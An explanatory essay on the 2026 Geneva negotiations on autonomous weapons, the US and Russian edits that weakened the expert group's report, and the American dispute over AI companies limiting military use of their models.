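The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its members normally decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. Before the group's final session, Thibodeau (2026) wrote in *Expert Backgrounder* that the meeting could be pivotal.

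On the last day of that session, US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text in private, according to a Washington Post investigation that IANS summarises. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable" from the requirements for autonomous weapons and deleted a provision for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The final report also omits the draft's references to explainability, traceability, and the design and development of the weapons. It keeps the statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgement.

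These passages mattered most for sensor error. Without "reliable", the text gives nobody a reason to measure false alarms, and without traceability, nobody has to keep the recording that would explain one. Designers choose the sensors and thresholds long before a commander uses the weapon, so a text that covers only use leaves out those choices. Three months earlier, the White House had ordered that the American military's AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A government can consistently require this of its contractors while refusing to be bound to other states by the same requirement, but the refusal is hard to defend on technical grounds.

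Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the weakened report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The convention's Review Conference in November was supposed to decide whether to start. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), from a newsletter that openly favours a treaty, reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Most states then backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russia objected, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

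The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States wanted voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The critics have the better case on the legal outcome, since any member can still veto a binding text in 2028. But the group can still write useful technical rules on testing and recording, which states could adopt individually even if the text never becomes law.

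Support for a treaty is broad, but sources differ on what the count of 98 states includes. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* describes them all as supporters in its headline, but JURIST describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

Supporters could move the talks to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In November 2025, its disarmament committee backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia opposed, but the resolution did not start treaty negotiations. States can also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions after talks under the CCW had stalled. That treaty is still active, and its members met in Laos in the autumn of 2026 (Fruet, 2026, *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*). But the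 United States, Russia and China never joined it. An autonomous weapons treaty without them might still influence manufacturers and smaller armies, but it would not bind the forces most likely to put rival swarms close together.

### The American dispute over AI companies' limits

In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over, among other things, the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The June memorandum favors the government. It requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though this requirement can be waived for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026),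 a law firm's analysis, interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

A company has a good argument for such limits because it knows its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does. A general-purpose model may never have been tested on thermal images of a coast at dusk, and refusing an untested use is ordinary product safety. The government can answer that commanders, unlike suppliers, are accountable to elected leaders, and that no supplier should be able to switch off a base's defences during an attack.

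The ban on unapproved changes helps with false alarms, because an unannounced update would make every earlier test out of date. But it could also delay a repair if a company finds a fault and has to wait for permission to fix it.

A contract that forbids "fully autonomous weapons" is difficult for the supplier to enforce, because the supplier cannot see classified operations and a single setting may determine whether a weapon is fully autonomous. A duty to disclose known failures would be easier to check. The supplier would list the conditions in which its model has performed badly or has not been tested, and the military would have to test the model in those conditions before using it. An auditor with a security clearance could compare the supplier's list with the military's tests.
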